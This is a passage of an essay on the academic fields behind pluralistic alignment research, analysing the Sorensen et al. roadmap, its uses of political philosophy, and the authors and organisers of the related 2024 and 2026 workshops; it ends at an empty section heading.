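# Who writes pluralistic alignment research: the academic fields of its authors and venues

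## What pluralistic alignment is and how an author's field can be counted

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems represent or serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting the systems to one averaged preference. It is a branch of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of the papers come out of computer science departments, though the name sounds like political philosophy. Counting authors can partly show which field has written this work since 2023 and which field its questions came from, once one has decided what to count.

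### What averaging loses

Developers commonly align a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it on people's ratings of its answers. The model writes two or more answers to a question, and raters pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict a score for any answer. Developers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

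Each answer gets one score, whoever the raters were. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this method assumes an "average" human preference for the model to fit, and so treats disagreement between raters as noise.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates this loss with an invented example about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep car access as it is. If the raters were residents of this city, a reward model fitted to their choices would rank one position highest, and the language model would learn to favour it with everyone who asks. Users would get no sign that much of the city wanted something else.

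Sorensen and colleagues propose three targets in place of the single favourite. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, here all three positions. A steerably pluralistic model follows whichever perspective someone chooses, such as one that prioritises access for people with limited mobility. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of answers in a population, so if asked many times, it gives the three positions roughly 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time.

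Averages can mislead even under the distributional target. In a second invented case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. People in one group choose option A with probability 0.8 and people in the other with probability 0.2, but the model swaps these probabilities. Across the whole population, humans and the model both choose A half the time, so they match exactly, but the model is off by 0.6 for each group. Whether the evaluator notices the error depends on which groups they compare. Choosing the groups means deciding whose opinions count, which people had long asked about governments before they asked it about software.

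### Three accounts of its origin

Political theorists, who work in both philosophy and politics departments, study legitimacy, justice and democracy. On what could be called the theorist account, they supplied the agenda of pluralistic alignment research. They have long asked how one set of rules can be acceptable to people who disagree about what matters, and an AI system that millions of people share raises that question again. Sorensen and colleagues cite Tocqueville, Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls among the theorists who have praised political pluralism.

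On the borrowing account, computer scientists built the field for their own reasons and adopted the theorists' words. The same paper gives several such reasons. Users want to customise their systems, a general-purpose model has to serve many kinds of user, and a single score discards the information in raters' disagreement. An engineer could reach all of these ideas without reading Berlin. The theorists cited in a paper's introduction also may not have influenced the rest of it.

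Another account is convergence, in which several fields reached the problem at about the same time. Social choice theorists study mathematically how votes or preferences combine into a group decision. Survey researchers measure how opinions spread through a population, and researchers of deliberation study how groups decide by talking. Wu and Bodhwani place pluralistic alignment among three neighbouring literatures: cultural alignment, personalisation, and perspectivist language processing, which keeps the conflicting labels people give a text instead of settling on one correct label. These are largely computing literatures, so on their own they would be convergence within one field and would fit the borrowing account equally well.

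### Field groups and two ways to assign an author

Five field groups are enough to tell these accounts apart.

| Field group | Who belongs in it | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing (human-computer interaction also shown separately) | Departments of computer science, electrical engineering or statistics; AI research institutes | A philosopher on the staff of a computer science department |
| Philosophy and political theory | Philosophy departments; theorists in politics departments | A theorist who prints only "Department of Political Science" |
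| Empirical political science | Political scientists who work with surveys, elections or other data | A political scientist who mostly builds language-processing tools |
| Other social and behavioural science | Economics, psychology, sociology, communication | An economist who proves theorems about voting |
| Other or unknown | Law, medicine and other fields; people who print only a company's name | Staff of AI companies |

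One way to assign an author to a field is by printed affiliation, the department or employer named on the paper. Anyone can check it, and nearly every author has one. An author who prints two departments counts once, under the first, with the second noted. The other way is by doctoral field, the subject of the author's doctorate, which is recorded beside the affiliation wherever a public academic page states it. The two will often differ, and the differences are worth showing because they tend to involve the people the rival accounts are about.

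Company staff are the largest group whose printed affiliation doesn't show their field. Wu and Bodhwani, for example, list "Amazon Science" and no department. *AI Ethics Statements*, a 2021 analysis of papers at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, counts 122 papers by industry authors alone, 613 by industry and academic authors together, and 1,163 by academic authors alone, so about 39% of the papers had at least one company author. That analysis sorted affiliations only into academia and industry, so it doesn't show anyone's subject. Coding all company staff as computer scientists would be right for most of them, but it would misclassify the philosophers and psychologists whom AI companies employ. The count depends on a handful of philosophers, so a few such errors could change the answer. Company staff therefore stay "unknown" by affiliation, and their field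 has to come from their doctorate.

A philosopher employed by a computer science department would be classified under computing by affiliation and under philosophy by doctorate. The doctorate is the better guide to where that person's ideas came from, and the affiliation is the better guide to who pays for the work now. But a doctorate can be thirty years old, and doctoral students, who write a good deal of AI research, do not have one yet. Senior academics are also more likely than junior engineers to have a public page that names their doctorate.

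Neither method works for people trained in two fields. A politics department is also ambiguous, since theorists and survey researchers list the same affiliation, and only their publications or personal pages distinguish them.

### How earlier studies sorted authors

Researchers who study scientific literature quantitatively have faced these problems before, mostly with samples too large to look up each author. Their solutions are easiest to compare using a hypothetical philosopher who works in a philosophy department and has written five papers, three of them for machine learning conferences.

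Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, took a paper's field from the journal or conference that published it. They worked with 1,090,138 papers and scored each author by the fraction of that author's papers in computer science, mathematics and statistics. Our philosopher would score 0.6. This rule suits their question of how AI techniques spread into other sciences, but it would not work here, because a philosopher's papers at machine learning conferences would count as computer science.

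When an author's field is inferred from publication history, the result depends on the threshold. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (Gao and Wang, 2023) assigned each author the discipline in which they had published most often, breaking ties at random. If the database files the three conference papers under computer science, this method classifies the philosopher as a computer scientist. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) sorted publications into computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, or social sciences and humanities. It gave an author a single label only if at least 90% of their earlier publications fell in one category, and a double label otherwise. The philosopher, at 60%, would get a double label, and any team that included them would count as interdisciplinary.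 The paper's main results held at thresholds of 80% and 75%.

Gao and Wang write that the subject of an author's doctorate or the author's department would be most informative, but they used publications because their database of 74.6 million publications included neither. Pluralistic alignment is small enough that a researcher can look up both by hand, which is the main advantage of counting a small field.

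Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted people by topic. They drew up 114 keywords for AI safety and 102 for AI ethics, filtered the proceedings of twelve conferences down to 6,442 papers, and classed each paper and then each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to which keywords matched. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two authors of the same class. This figure describes subject matter, so a philosopher would count as a safety researcher or an ethicist depending on the words in their abstracts, whatever their training. When they linked papers that shared authors, the same measure was 71.2%. A few papers with mixed authorship make a literature look better connected than the people who write it, so choosing to count papers instead of people can change a result by more than ten points.

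The nearest precedent for using printed affiliations is from library and information science. *Characteristics of LIS Research Articles Affecting Their Citation Impact* (2023) coded each author's discipline from the affiliation in the article, and used reference works and the internet when that was incomplete. It then credited each article once with every discipline on its byline, regardless of how many authors came from each. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of work on bias in automated decisions, also labelled authors by hand. It found that many computer scientists who did no legal work listed "Law" among their backgrounds, mostly because fairness has legal implications. Alignment researchers are likely to list "political philosophy" or "democracy" on their web pages in the same way, so a list of interests is no basis for assigning a field.

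There is also a small precedent for using doctorates to determine an author's field. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) interviewed computer scientists who held a doctorate in the subject and worked in a computer science laboratory. Some of them still named computational social science or social network analysis as their main area. Conversely, Markus and Gilardi list a Department of Political Science as their affiliation but describe themselves as computational social scientists. Under the five groups, they count as empirical political science.

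### Author share and paper share

A field's share of a literature depends on whether we count authors or papers. Suppose a literature consists of two papers, one by twelve computer scientists and one by a single philosopher. Philosophy's author share, its fraction of all authors, is 1/13, or about 8%. Its paper share, the fraction of papers with at least one author from the field, is 1/2.

The example exaggerates only a little, because philosophers usually write alone. Academic Analytics (2022), a company that sells data on university research, found that 70% of the philosophy journal articles in its database for 2015 to 2018 had a single author. *The Demise of Single-Authored Publications in Computer Science* (2020) puts the figure for computer science at 7.4% in 2018. The two databases cover different kinds of publication, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is large enough to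 survive most corrections. *The Globalization of Science* (2024) reports that the worldwide share of single-author articles in the social sciences fell from 49% in 2000 to 23% in 2020, while in the humanities it fell only from 67% to 56%. An author count will therefore underrepresent philosophers more than political scientists or psychologists.

Co-authorship can also make a field's share of authors differ from its share of papers. *Co-authorship patterns across disciplines over time* (2025) reports that co-authored articles in the humanities and social sciences usually have two or three authors, while most articles in the sciences and medicine have six to ten or more. If a sample had ten science papers with six authors each and ten humanities papers with two authors each, the humanities would have half of the papers but a quarter of the authors.

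Paper share has the opposite fault, because a single author is enough to count a paper for a field. If a second philosopher joined the twelve-author paper in the first example as its thirteenth author, philosophy's author share would rise to 2/14, about 14%, but its paper share would rise to 100%, even though the new author may have contributed only one paragraph. Paper shares can also add up to more than 100%, since a paper can count for several fields. A report should give both shares. If the same person appears on several papers, it should also specify whether it counts distinct people or every name on every byline.

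Both will miss some influence. A contributor to Daily Nous (2017), a philosophy news site, observed that philosophers collaborate a great deal through argument, though usually in ways that do not make the other party an author. Petrovich (2021), in *Acknowledgments. Informal Collaboration and Symbolic Power in Recent Analytic Philosophy*, analysed the acknowledgements of 2,073 articles from five philosophy journals as a record of who had helped whom. A theorist who talked a computer science team out of a bad definition may likewise appear only in the paper's acknowledgements.

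### The four tests

Counting authors cannot by itself show who set an agenda, because one widely read paper could set it for a thousand people in another field. Authorship is therefore only one of four tests. The others are priority (who raised the question first), use (whether a political idea shapes a paper's method), and control (who runs the venues). Each of the three accounts predicts something different.

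| Test | Theorist account | Borrowing account | Convergence account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Philosophy and political theory have a substantial paper share, above all among early papers | Computing has nearly all authors and nearly all papers | Several groups have a sizeable paper share, often on the same papers |
| Priority | Theorists pose the question first and technical authors build on them | Technical authors pose it first, or without knowing the theorists' work | Separate early papers in several fields, with few links between them |
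| Use | Remove the political idea and the method changes | Remove it and only the names change | Different methods depend on ideas from different fields |
| Control | Theorists organise the workshops and edit the collections | Computer scientists organise them, at their own conferences | Organisers come from several fields, or each field has its own venue |

Authorship is the easiest test to run, but it separates the three accounts least. Computer scientists write most AI research whatever its topic, so we should expect a large computing share under all three. Markus and colleagues give a rough baseline from the sentences expressing ethical or social concerns in 101,919 technical AI papers published from 2014 to 2024. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49.0% of those sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. Over the same years, the share from teams with a social scientist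 or humanist and no natural scientist fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The last figure somewhat understates social scientists' presence, because teams that mix all three kinds of field are counted separately and the sample leaves out philosophy and political science journals. The overall mix of teams is also unclear, since the text puts interdisciplinary teams at about 75% of the total while the caption to the relevant graph gives computer scientists the majority. Still, it would be unsurprising if four in five authors on pluralistic alignment were computer scientists, while a philosophy share well above the baseline would be notable.

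Dates are hard to establish. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early attempt to measure that field, counted papers, journals and keywords but not authors' fields. It warns that a considerable amount of interesting work never reaches peer-reviewed outlets and appears as preprints or blog posts. Journal dates also lag, and a philosophy article may circulate long before it is published, so the fair comparison is between first public versions. Besides earlier dates, the theorist account requires that the later authors knew the earlier work. A citation is weak evidence of this. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations partly because citations are an imperfect signal of how people received an idea.

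Counting by the ideas a paper uses requires reading the papers, and it leaves the most room for judgement. The test is whether the definition, the training objective or the experiment would change if the political idea were removed. A theory of fair voting that determines how to combine raters' scores passes easily, while a line about Tocqueville in the introduction fails. The Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time, is a borderline case. Sorensen and colleagues generalise it to mean the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and that set would work the same under another name. A defender of the theorist account could reply that the political content lies in the restriction to *reasonable* answers rather than in the name.

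Control covers the workshop organisers, programme committees and journal editors who write the call for papers and choose among the submissions. It affects authorship, because a workshop at a machine learning conference draws on people who already attend that conference, and a political theorist has little professional reason to travel to one. A lopsided author count at such a workshop is therefore partly due to where the organisers held it, and treating control and authorship as separate evidence of the theorists' absence would count the same fact twice.

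## The 2024 roadmap and the group that wrote it

Sorensen and colleagues presented their roadmap in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where almost any author list would lean towards computer science. All of the roadmap's authors come from computing, but its reference list is more mixed, and the team behind the group's previous paper on the subject included a philosopher. The authors' fields are therefore easy to establish, but it is harder to find out what the political ideas contribute.

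### Twelve authors in computing

Ten of the twelve authors list the University of Washington's computer science department first. Four of these add a second affiliation: Jillian Fisher lists statistics at the same university, Mitchell Gordon lists electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, and Liwei Jiang and Yejin Choi list the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Jared Moore lists computer science at Stanford, and Nouha Dziri lists only the Allen Institute. All twelve therefore count as computing authors, and none as philosophy or political theory authors. Nobody lists a human-computer interaction department, but Gordon's earlier work on "jury learning", the basis for one of the roadmap's benchmarks, appeared at CHI, that field's main conference.

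Doctorates change little. Choi, Gordon, Dziri and Tim Althoff hold theirs in computer science, while Sorensen and several others were still doctoral students.

Christopher Rytting is the hardest author to assign to a field. He lists computer science as his affiliation, but he also co-wrote "Out of One, Many", a study in the journal *Political Analysis* that used a language model to imitate survey respondents. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the group's previous paper, cites an article on using AI to improve online political conversations, which Sorensen and Rytting wrote with the political scientists Argyle, Busby and Gubler. So at least two of the twelve authors had already worked with political scientists, though these were researchers who collect data on public opinion, not theorists.

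The twelve authors thank five people for feedback, including Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind whose 2020 paper on values and alignment they also cite. The acknowledgment does not show what he advised or whether they followed it.

DARPA (the US military's research agency), the Office of Naval Research, the Institute for Humane Studies and the Allen Institute funded the work. The Institute for Humane Studies supports scholarship in the classical liberal tradition and is the most likely of the four to care about political pluralism for its own sake. DARPA and the Allen Institute had already funded *Value Kaleidoscope*, and DARPA did so under the same contract.

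### What the roadmap defines

Sorensen and colleagues formally define each of their three targets. For a question *x*, an answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively or an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or large parts of the population would agree with it. The Overton window W(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output for *x* is exactly W(*x*).

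The other two definitions mostly restate their targets in symbols. The steerable definition adds an attribute *a*, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value, and requires the answer to be consistent with *a* or follow from it. The distributional definition adds a group of people G for the model to match.

There are also three kinds of benchmark, or standard tests for comparing models. A multi-objective benchmark reports separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can change how it weights such qualities on request. A jury-pluralistic benchmark represents each rater separately, then combines the ratings by an explicit rule.

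The roadmap's one experiment concerns the distributional target. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that the usual alignment training moves models further from the spread of human opinion. They tested models from the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families, comparing versions from before and after that training on multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a personality inventory. They averaged each model's answer probabilities over five prompts and measured the gap from the human answers with Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

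The aligned version was further from the human answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. For Gemma, an open model from Google, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questions, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 results, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original versions and they could not confirm that their "before" model had not already been aligned. They call the findings initial. Survey research passes the use test here because the surveys supplied the human distribution for the comparison. The experiment did not use political theory.

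### Where the theorists appear

The roadmap has 135 references. By subject, about 100 are in computing, 16 are in philosophy and political theory, three are from political science journals, and roughly a dozen are in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The other four are a dictionary entry, a quotation attributed to Einstein, a law article and an essay in feminist theory. Philosophy accounts for about 12% of the references, though none of the roadmap's authors are from that field. Some placements are debatable, but no reasonable re-sorting would change that share much.

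Sorensen and colleagues cite eight of the 16 philosophical works in a single sentence. It supports the fourth of their five arguments for pluralism, which is that many societies value pluralism in itself. The sentence cites Tocqueville, Berlin and Rawls on political pluralism; Nagel, Kekes and Raz on moral and value pluralism; and Wright and Sher on pluralist theories of truth. Of these, only Rawls comes up again.

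The sentence shows that respected thinkers have admired pluralism, but no definition depends on any of the names. The grouping is also loose, since Berlin is listed under political pluralism although the closing pages of the essay they cite, "Two Concepts of Liberty", are a classic statement of value pluralism. They cite Rawls again, this time for *A Theory of Justice*, together with Kant, for the remark that seeing several answers encourages deliberation rather than snap judgement.

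Two of the other philosophical references are works by Gabriel, one of them with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, about what alignment should aim at. The roadmap also cites Hélène Landemore and Scott Page for the point that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas for the criticism that RLHF amounts to "preference-based utilitarianism".

Only two of the philosophical works cited bear directly on the technical framework, and both raise difficulties for it. They are an encyclopedia entry on incommensurable values and William MacAskill's paper on moral uncertainty as a voting problem, cited for the worry that one person with extreme ratings can dominate a sum. Sorensen and colleagues use philosophy to motivate their definitions and later to discuss their limits, but cite none of it in the definitions themselves.

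### The Overton window

The roadmap takes its definition of the Overton window as a political term from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and cites no political scientist for it. The dictionary's window covers only ideas about public policy and social issues that the public accepts. The roadmap's own window, W(*x*), applies to any question and can include an answer that few people believe if evidence supports it. One suggested use is writing mathematical proofs, where several approaches may be valid.

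The best case for a political reading rests on the word "reasonable", which is also a central term in Rawls. For him, reasonable citizens are willing to offer one another fair terms of cooperation and accept that honest people will go on disagreeing. In the roadmap, a view counts as reasonable if evidence supports it or enough people hold it. Suppose 30% of a population would deny a minority the vote. That view falls inside the window unless a developer excludes it, but Rawls would call it unreasonable however many people held it. Sorensen and colleagues do allow "top-down restrictions" on the window, such as for safety, but they don't say which political principle should guide them, so the window fails the use test.

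### Incommensurable values

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. A trade-off steerable benchmark needs such a unit because it combines separate scores using what Sorensen and colleagues call a commensurating function, such as a weighted sum.

Suppose a model can answer boldly, scoring 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, or cautiously, scoring 6 and 8. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the bold style scores higher, 7.5 to 6.6. If the weights are swapped, the cautious style scores higher, 7.4 to 5.5. A model that does well on the benchmark changes its style when the weights change. Both calculations assume a rate of exchange between helpfulness and harmlessness, which someone who believes in incommensurable values would reject.

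Sorensen and colleagues write that many philosophers who accept value pluralism think values "cannot be traded off". They concede that their benchmark, along with most of machine learning, is incompatible with this view, and add that the jury benchmark also assumes values can be traded off.

The concession may be broader than necessary. Philosophers often distinguish incommensurable values, which share no unit, from incomparable ones, which nobody can rank even in a particular case. Someone who believes only that values lack a common unit would reject the weighted sum but could still judge the cautious answer better for a given user.

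The multi-objective benchmark suits such a person better. It reports each score separately and puts at the top every model that no other model matches on all objectives and beats on at least one. The bold and cautious styles would both stay there, since neither is better on both counts. But Sorensen and colleagues justify this benchmark by the need to make trade-offs explicit, and they suggest a commensurating function to combine the scores whenever a user needs a single ranking. They could have designed the benchmark without a theory of incommensurability. Incommensurability therefore fails the use test here too, although they are unusually candid about the conflict.

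### The "Rawlsian" welfare function

For the jury benchmark, Sorensen and colleagues need a rule that turns many raters' scores into one. They use a family of welfare functions, which are formulas for rating an outcome by how well off it leaves each person:

w_α = [ (1/n) × Σ j_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

Here j_i is the rating from juror i, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality between ratings. At α = 0 the rule is the ordinary average, which ranks answers in the same order as the sum of their ratings. As α grows, low ratings count for more, and in the limit only the lowest counts. Sorensen and colleagues label α = 0 "Utilitarian" and the limit "max-min/Rawlsian". At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the ratings) is used instead.

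Take two jurors and two answers. Answer A gets ratings of 9 and 1, and answer B gets 4 and 4.

| α | Score of A (9, 1) | Score of B (4, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 3 | 4 | B |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4 | B |
| ∞ (minimum) | 1 | 4 | B |

A wins 10 to 8 by the sum, but B wins 4 to 1 by the minimum. With these ratings the result changes at α = 0.5, so whoever sets α decides which answer the model learns to give.

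Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. It applies to a society's basic institutions, after equal liberties and fair opportunity are secure. It distributes primary goods, such as income, wealth and positions of authority, whereas the jury function distributes satisfaction with a single answer.

The difference matters for people who are hard to please. Suppose a third juror rates nearly everything 1 and occasionally gives a 2. If one answer gets 8, 8 and 1 and another gets 3, 3 and 2, the second has the higher minimum and is chosen only because of her. Under Rawls's principle, a person's share depends on the goods they have, so being hard to please gives nobody a claim to more.

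The function would therefore be the same without the word "Rawlsian". Economists have long used the word for any rule that maximises the minimum, and Sorensen and colleagues cite an AI paper for the label (Bakker and colleagues, 2022), not Rawls. For the function, they also cite a book on fair division by the economist Hervé Moulin. The outside influence on this part of the roadmap came from economics. Welfare economics does pass the use test, because the jury benchmark would have nothing to maximise without an explicit rule for combining people's ratings.

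### The philosopher on the previous paper

The group's 2023 paper, *Value Kaleidoscope*, had a different mix of authors. One of the thirteen, Tasioulas, lists the philosophy department at Oxford, so philosophy's share by affiliation was about 8%. Sydney Levine is a cognitive scientist but lists only the Allen Institute, so a count by affiliation puts her in computing.

Only Sorensen, Jiang, Dziri, Choi and Ximing Lu worked on both papers. Tasioulas, Levine and six others are not on the roadmap, and seven people joined, including Moore, whom the 2023 team had thanked for his comments. The two papers have 20 distinct authors, one of them from a philosophy department, so philosophy accounts for 5% of the authors but is represented on 50% of the papers. The author list doesn't show why anyone is missing, though the roadmap still cites Tasioulas.

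The two papers also address different questions. *Value Kaleidoscope* is mainly about conflict between values within one decision, such as whether to lie to protect a friend's feelings. The team had GPT-4 write 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 everyday situations. In a check of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the items. The team then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to produce such lists and to predict whether each item supports or opposes an action. For example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

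Value pluralism passes the use test here because the dataset records several considerations per situation, which may conflict, whereas a dataset built without it could have recorded a single verdict. Sorensen and colleagues also distinguished value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, from relativism and from political pluralism, which concerns the benefits of diversity and the distribution of power among groups. The roadmap does not make this distinction.

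However, an optional extension turns the list into a verdict by multiplying each item's relevance by how strongly it supports or opposes the action, then adding up the results. If honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and fully opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and fully supports it, the verdict is against lying. This treats honesty and kindness as amounts on one scale, an assumption that many value pluralists reject. But the team says that Kaleido's main purpose is not to pass judgement, and users can give any value a weight of zero. The team also found that when Kaleido's verdict was close to balanced, other researchers were more likely to have classed the situation as ambiguous. A simple cut-off sorted ambiguous from clear cases with 81% accuracy.

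BuzzRobot's notice for a talk by Sorensen, *Aligning AI with Pluralistic Human Values*, presents the roadmap as building on this dataset and model. So a philosopher was a co-author when the group first took up pluralism, which gives some support to the theorist account. But the roadmap moved from conflict between values to disagreement between people, which is closer to political theory, and none of its authors was a theorist.

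### How later papers use the scheme

By 2026 the names of the three targets were in common use. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to define pluralism, and Wu and Bodhwani use them as the first axis of their survey. These two papers don't show how many others ignore the terms, but both are overviews, and neither offers a rival set of definitions.

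Researchers agree on the names but disagree somewhat about what they cover. The *Reflections* review counts personalisation and cultural alignment as forms of steerable pluralism, whereas Wu and Bodhwani treat both as related but separate literatures. Wu and Bodhwani also add a second axis for whether a model should match the judgements of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Sorensen and colleagues had already asked which population a general chatbot should represent, but left the question open.

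Overton pluralism has attracted the most technical work in these papers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits the roadmap with first formalising the concept, then uses RLHF to train a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer. An earlier method needed a set of community-specific models and another model to merge their outputs. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes a score that Poole-Dayan and colleagues devised to measure how many legitimate viewpoints a model covers. The score has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality, so a model that sounds neutral may be leaving viewpoints out.

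The Overton window's political meaning has also partly come back. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning* describes the window as "socially acceptable", a phrase closer to the dictionary definition than to the roadmap's test of evidence or support. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's 2025 framework, which *Coordinates of Capability* also describes, maps the political views that a model will express or refuse to express. Their window contains political opinions, as the dictionary's does, but it depends on what a model will say rather than on what the public accepts.

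The roadmap's treatment of incommensurability has changed even more in later accounts. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) repeats the three modes but bases pluralistic alignment on the "inherent incommensurability of human values". It does not convey that Sorensen and colleagues had declared one of their own benchmarks incompatible with that idea.

Other researchers have applied the scheme to new subjects. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) extend steerable pluralism from people to organisations, asking whether a language model weighs the facts of a case as an institution does. They fitted one statistical model to 1,000 fair-trial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and others to ten language models' decisions on the same cases, then compared the weights. The language models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, on a scale from −1 (opposite weights)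 to 1 (identical weights).

Weller and Barkett repeated the exercise on historical credit decisions in which lenders had given weight to applicants' sex and foreign-worker status, so matching the lenders more closely could mean more discrimination. The roadmap's definition of steerability does not settle whether a model should follow such a policy, and Sorensen and colleagues had left open which attributes a model should accept. Weller and Barkett took their method from psychology, where researchers have long used it to study expert judgement. Their paper lists only their universities, St. Gallen and Columbia, so both of their fields count as unknown by affiliation.

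*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) uses social theory more directly. It treats the three targets as useful starting points that don't adequately account for how societies organise and contest values. Drawing on the sociologist George Herbert Mead, it redefines the Overton window as the expectations attached to social roles rather than a list of viewpoints. It uses the sociology of Pierre Bourdieu to argue that a distribution of opinions also reflects power and institutional position, so a model that matches the distribution reproduces those too. The paper leaves the technical feasibility and effectiveness of these proposals for later work to assess.

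## The dedicated workshops of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 roadmap had twelve authors, all from computing, but a single team can lack a philosopher by chance. A workshop that takes papers from anyone is a better sample. The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop has run twice, each time for one day at a large machine learning conference, first at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 14 December 2024 and then at ICML in Seoul on 11 July 2026.

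At conferences of this size, teams of researchers propose workshops and the conference chooses among them. When NeurIPS (2024) announced its 56 workshops, it said that it had received many strong proposals on large language models and couldn't accept them all. Each team usually advertises its own call for papers, and it also invites the speakers and runs the reviewing. The organisers therefore decide most of what happens at a workshop, so they are the people to count for the control test.

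### Fourteen organisers

Fourteen people organised the two workshops, nine for each edition. Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Dongyeop Kang and Amy Zhang worked on both. The other five in 2024 were Mikhail Terekhov, Moksh Jain, Mitchell Gordon, Caglar Gulcehre and He He. In 2026 they were JinYeong Bak, Yohan Jo, Liwei Jiang, Taylor Sorensen and Kshitish Ghate.

The fourteen organisers of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop (2026) list only their universities, except for Sap, who lists Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, part of its school of computer science. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* gives departments for three more, Sorensen, Jiang and Gordon, all in computing. The other ten have to be coded from their published work, which is in machine learning, language processing or human-computer interaction, so all fourteen count as computing and none as philosophy, political science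 or another social science.

Sorensen, Jiang and Gordon co-wrote the roadmap, and Sap co-wrote the group's earlier paper, *Value Kaleidoscope*. So the people who defined the three kinds of pluralism have also helped decide, at both editions, what counts as a contribution to the subject. Gordon also taught the part on *Pluralistic and Collective Alignment* (2025) in a NeurIPS tutorial on human-AI alignment. These connections suggest that the network is small, as is normal for a young topic, and its members are computer scientists.

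This result fits the borrowing account, in which computer scientists built the field and adopted the theorists' words. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a political theorist is unlikely to think of proposing a workshop to ICML and might well run one on the same questions elsewhere. Social choice theorists, for example, already had their own series. *Save the date 19+20 October* (Heitzig, 2024) announced a meeting in that series, to be held at a European AI conference eight weeks before the NeurIPS event.

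### Speakers and panellists

Philosophers were better represented among the invited speakers. One at NeurIPS was Seth Lazar, whom the conference's entry for his *Keynote Talk* (2024) describes as a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University. His talk was called "Philosophical Foundations for Pluralistic Alignment", according to *NeurIPS Keynote* (Stone, 2025). Two computer scientists, Michael Bernstein of Stanford, who works on human-computer interaction (*Keynote Talk*, 2024), and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (*Keynote Talk*), also gave keynotes. Mitchell's took 45 minutes and the day's schedule had nine entries, so there was room for other speakers. One of these three speakers is a philosopher, but the share for the whole day may differ.

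For 2026 the organisers announced four speakers and three panellists. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who holds a joint post in philosophy and in software and societal systems at Carnegie Mellon, is the only philosopher among them. The other speakers were Alice Oh of KAIST, a South Korean university, Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia, and Gordon, one of the organisers in 2024. The panellists were Wei Xu of Georgia Tech, Jenny Ni of Google and Naman Goyal of Google DeepMind. Yi, Ni and Goyal work for companies, so their fields are "unknown" by affiliation, although Yi has a doctorate in computer science.

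| | People | Computing | Of whom human-computer interaction (at least) | Philosophy and political theory | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 organisers | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 speakers named above | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 organisers | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 speakers | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 panellists | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The table lists no political scientist, economist, psychologist or sociologist, unless one of the two panellists from Google is one. This is more surprising than the small number of philosophers, because survey research and welfare economics shaped the roadmap's methods and political philosophy did not.

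Two of the seven speakers named here are philosophers, though one different invitation would change that share a great deal. Still, keynotes are few, and the organisers of both editions gave one to a philosopher, evidently because they thought philosophers had something to tell machine learning researchers. The invitations show interest in theory, but they don't show that theorists have any control, because a keynote speaker doesn't review papers or write the next call.

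By June, the organisers had announced four keynotes for the 2026 workshop but not their titles. In 2024, the philosopher spoke about the foundations of the whole field.

### Who wrote the papers in 2024

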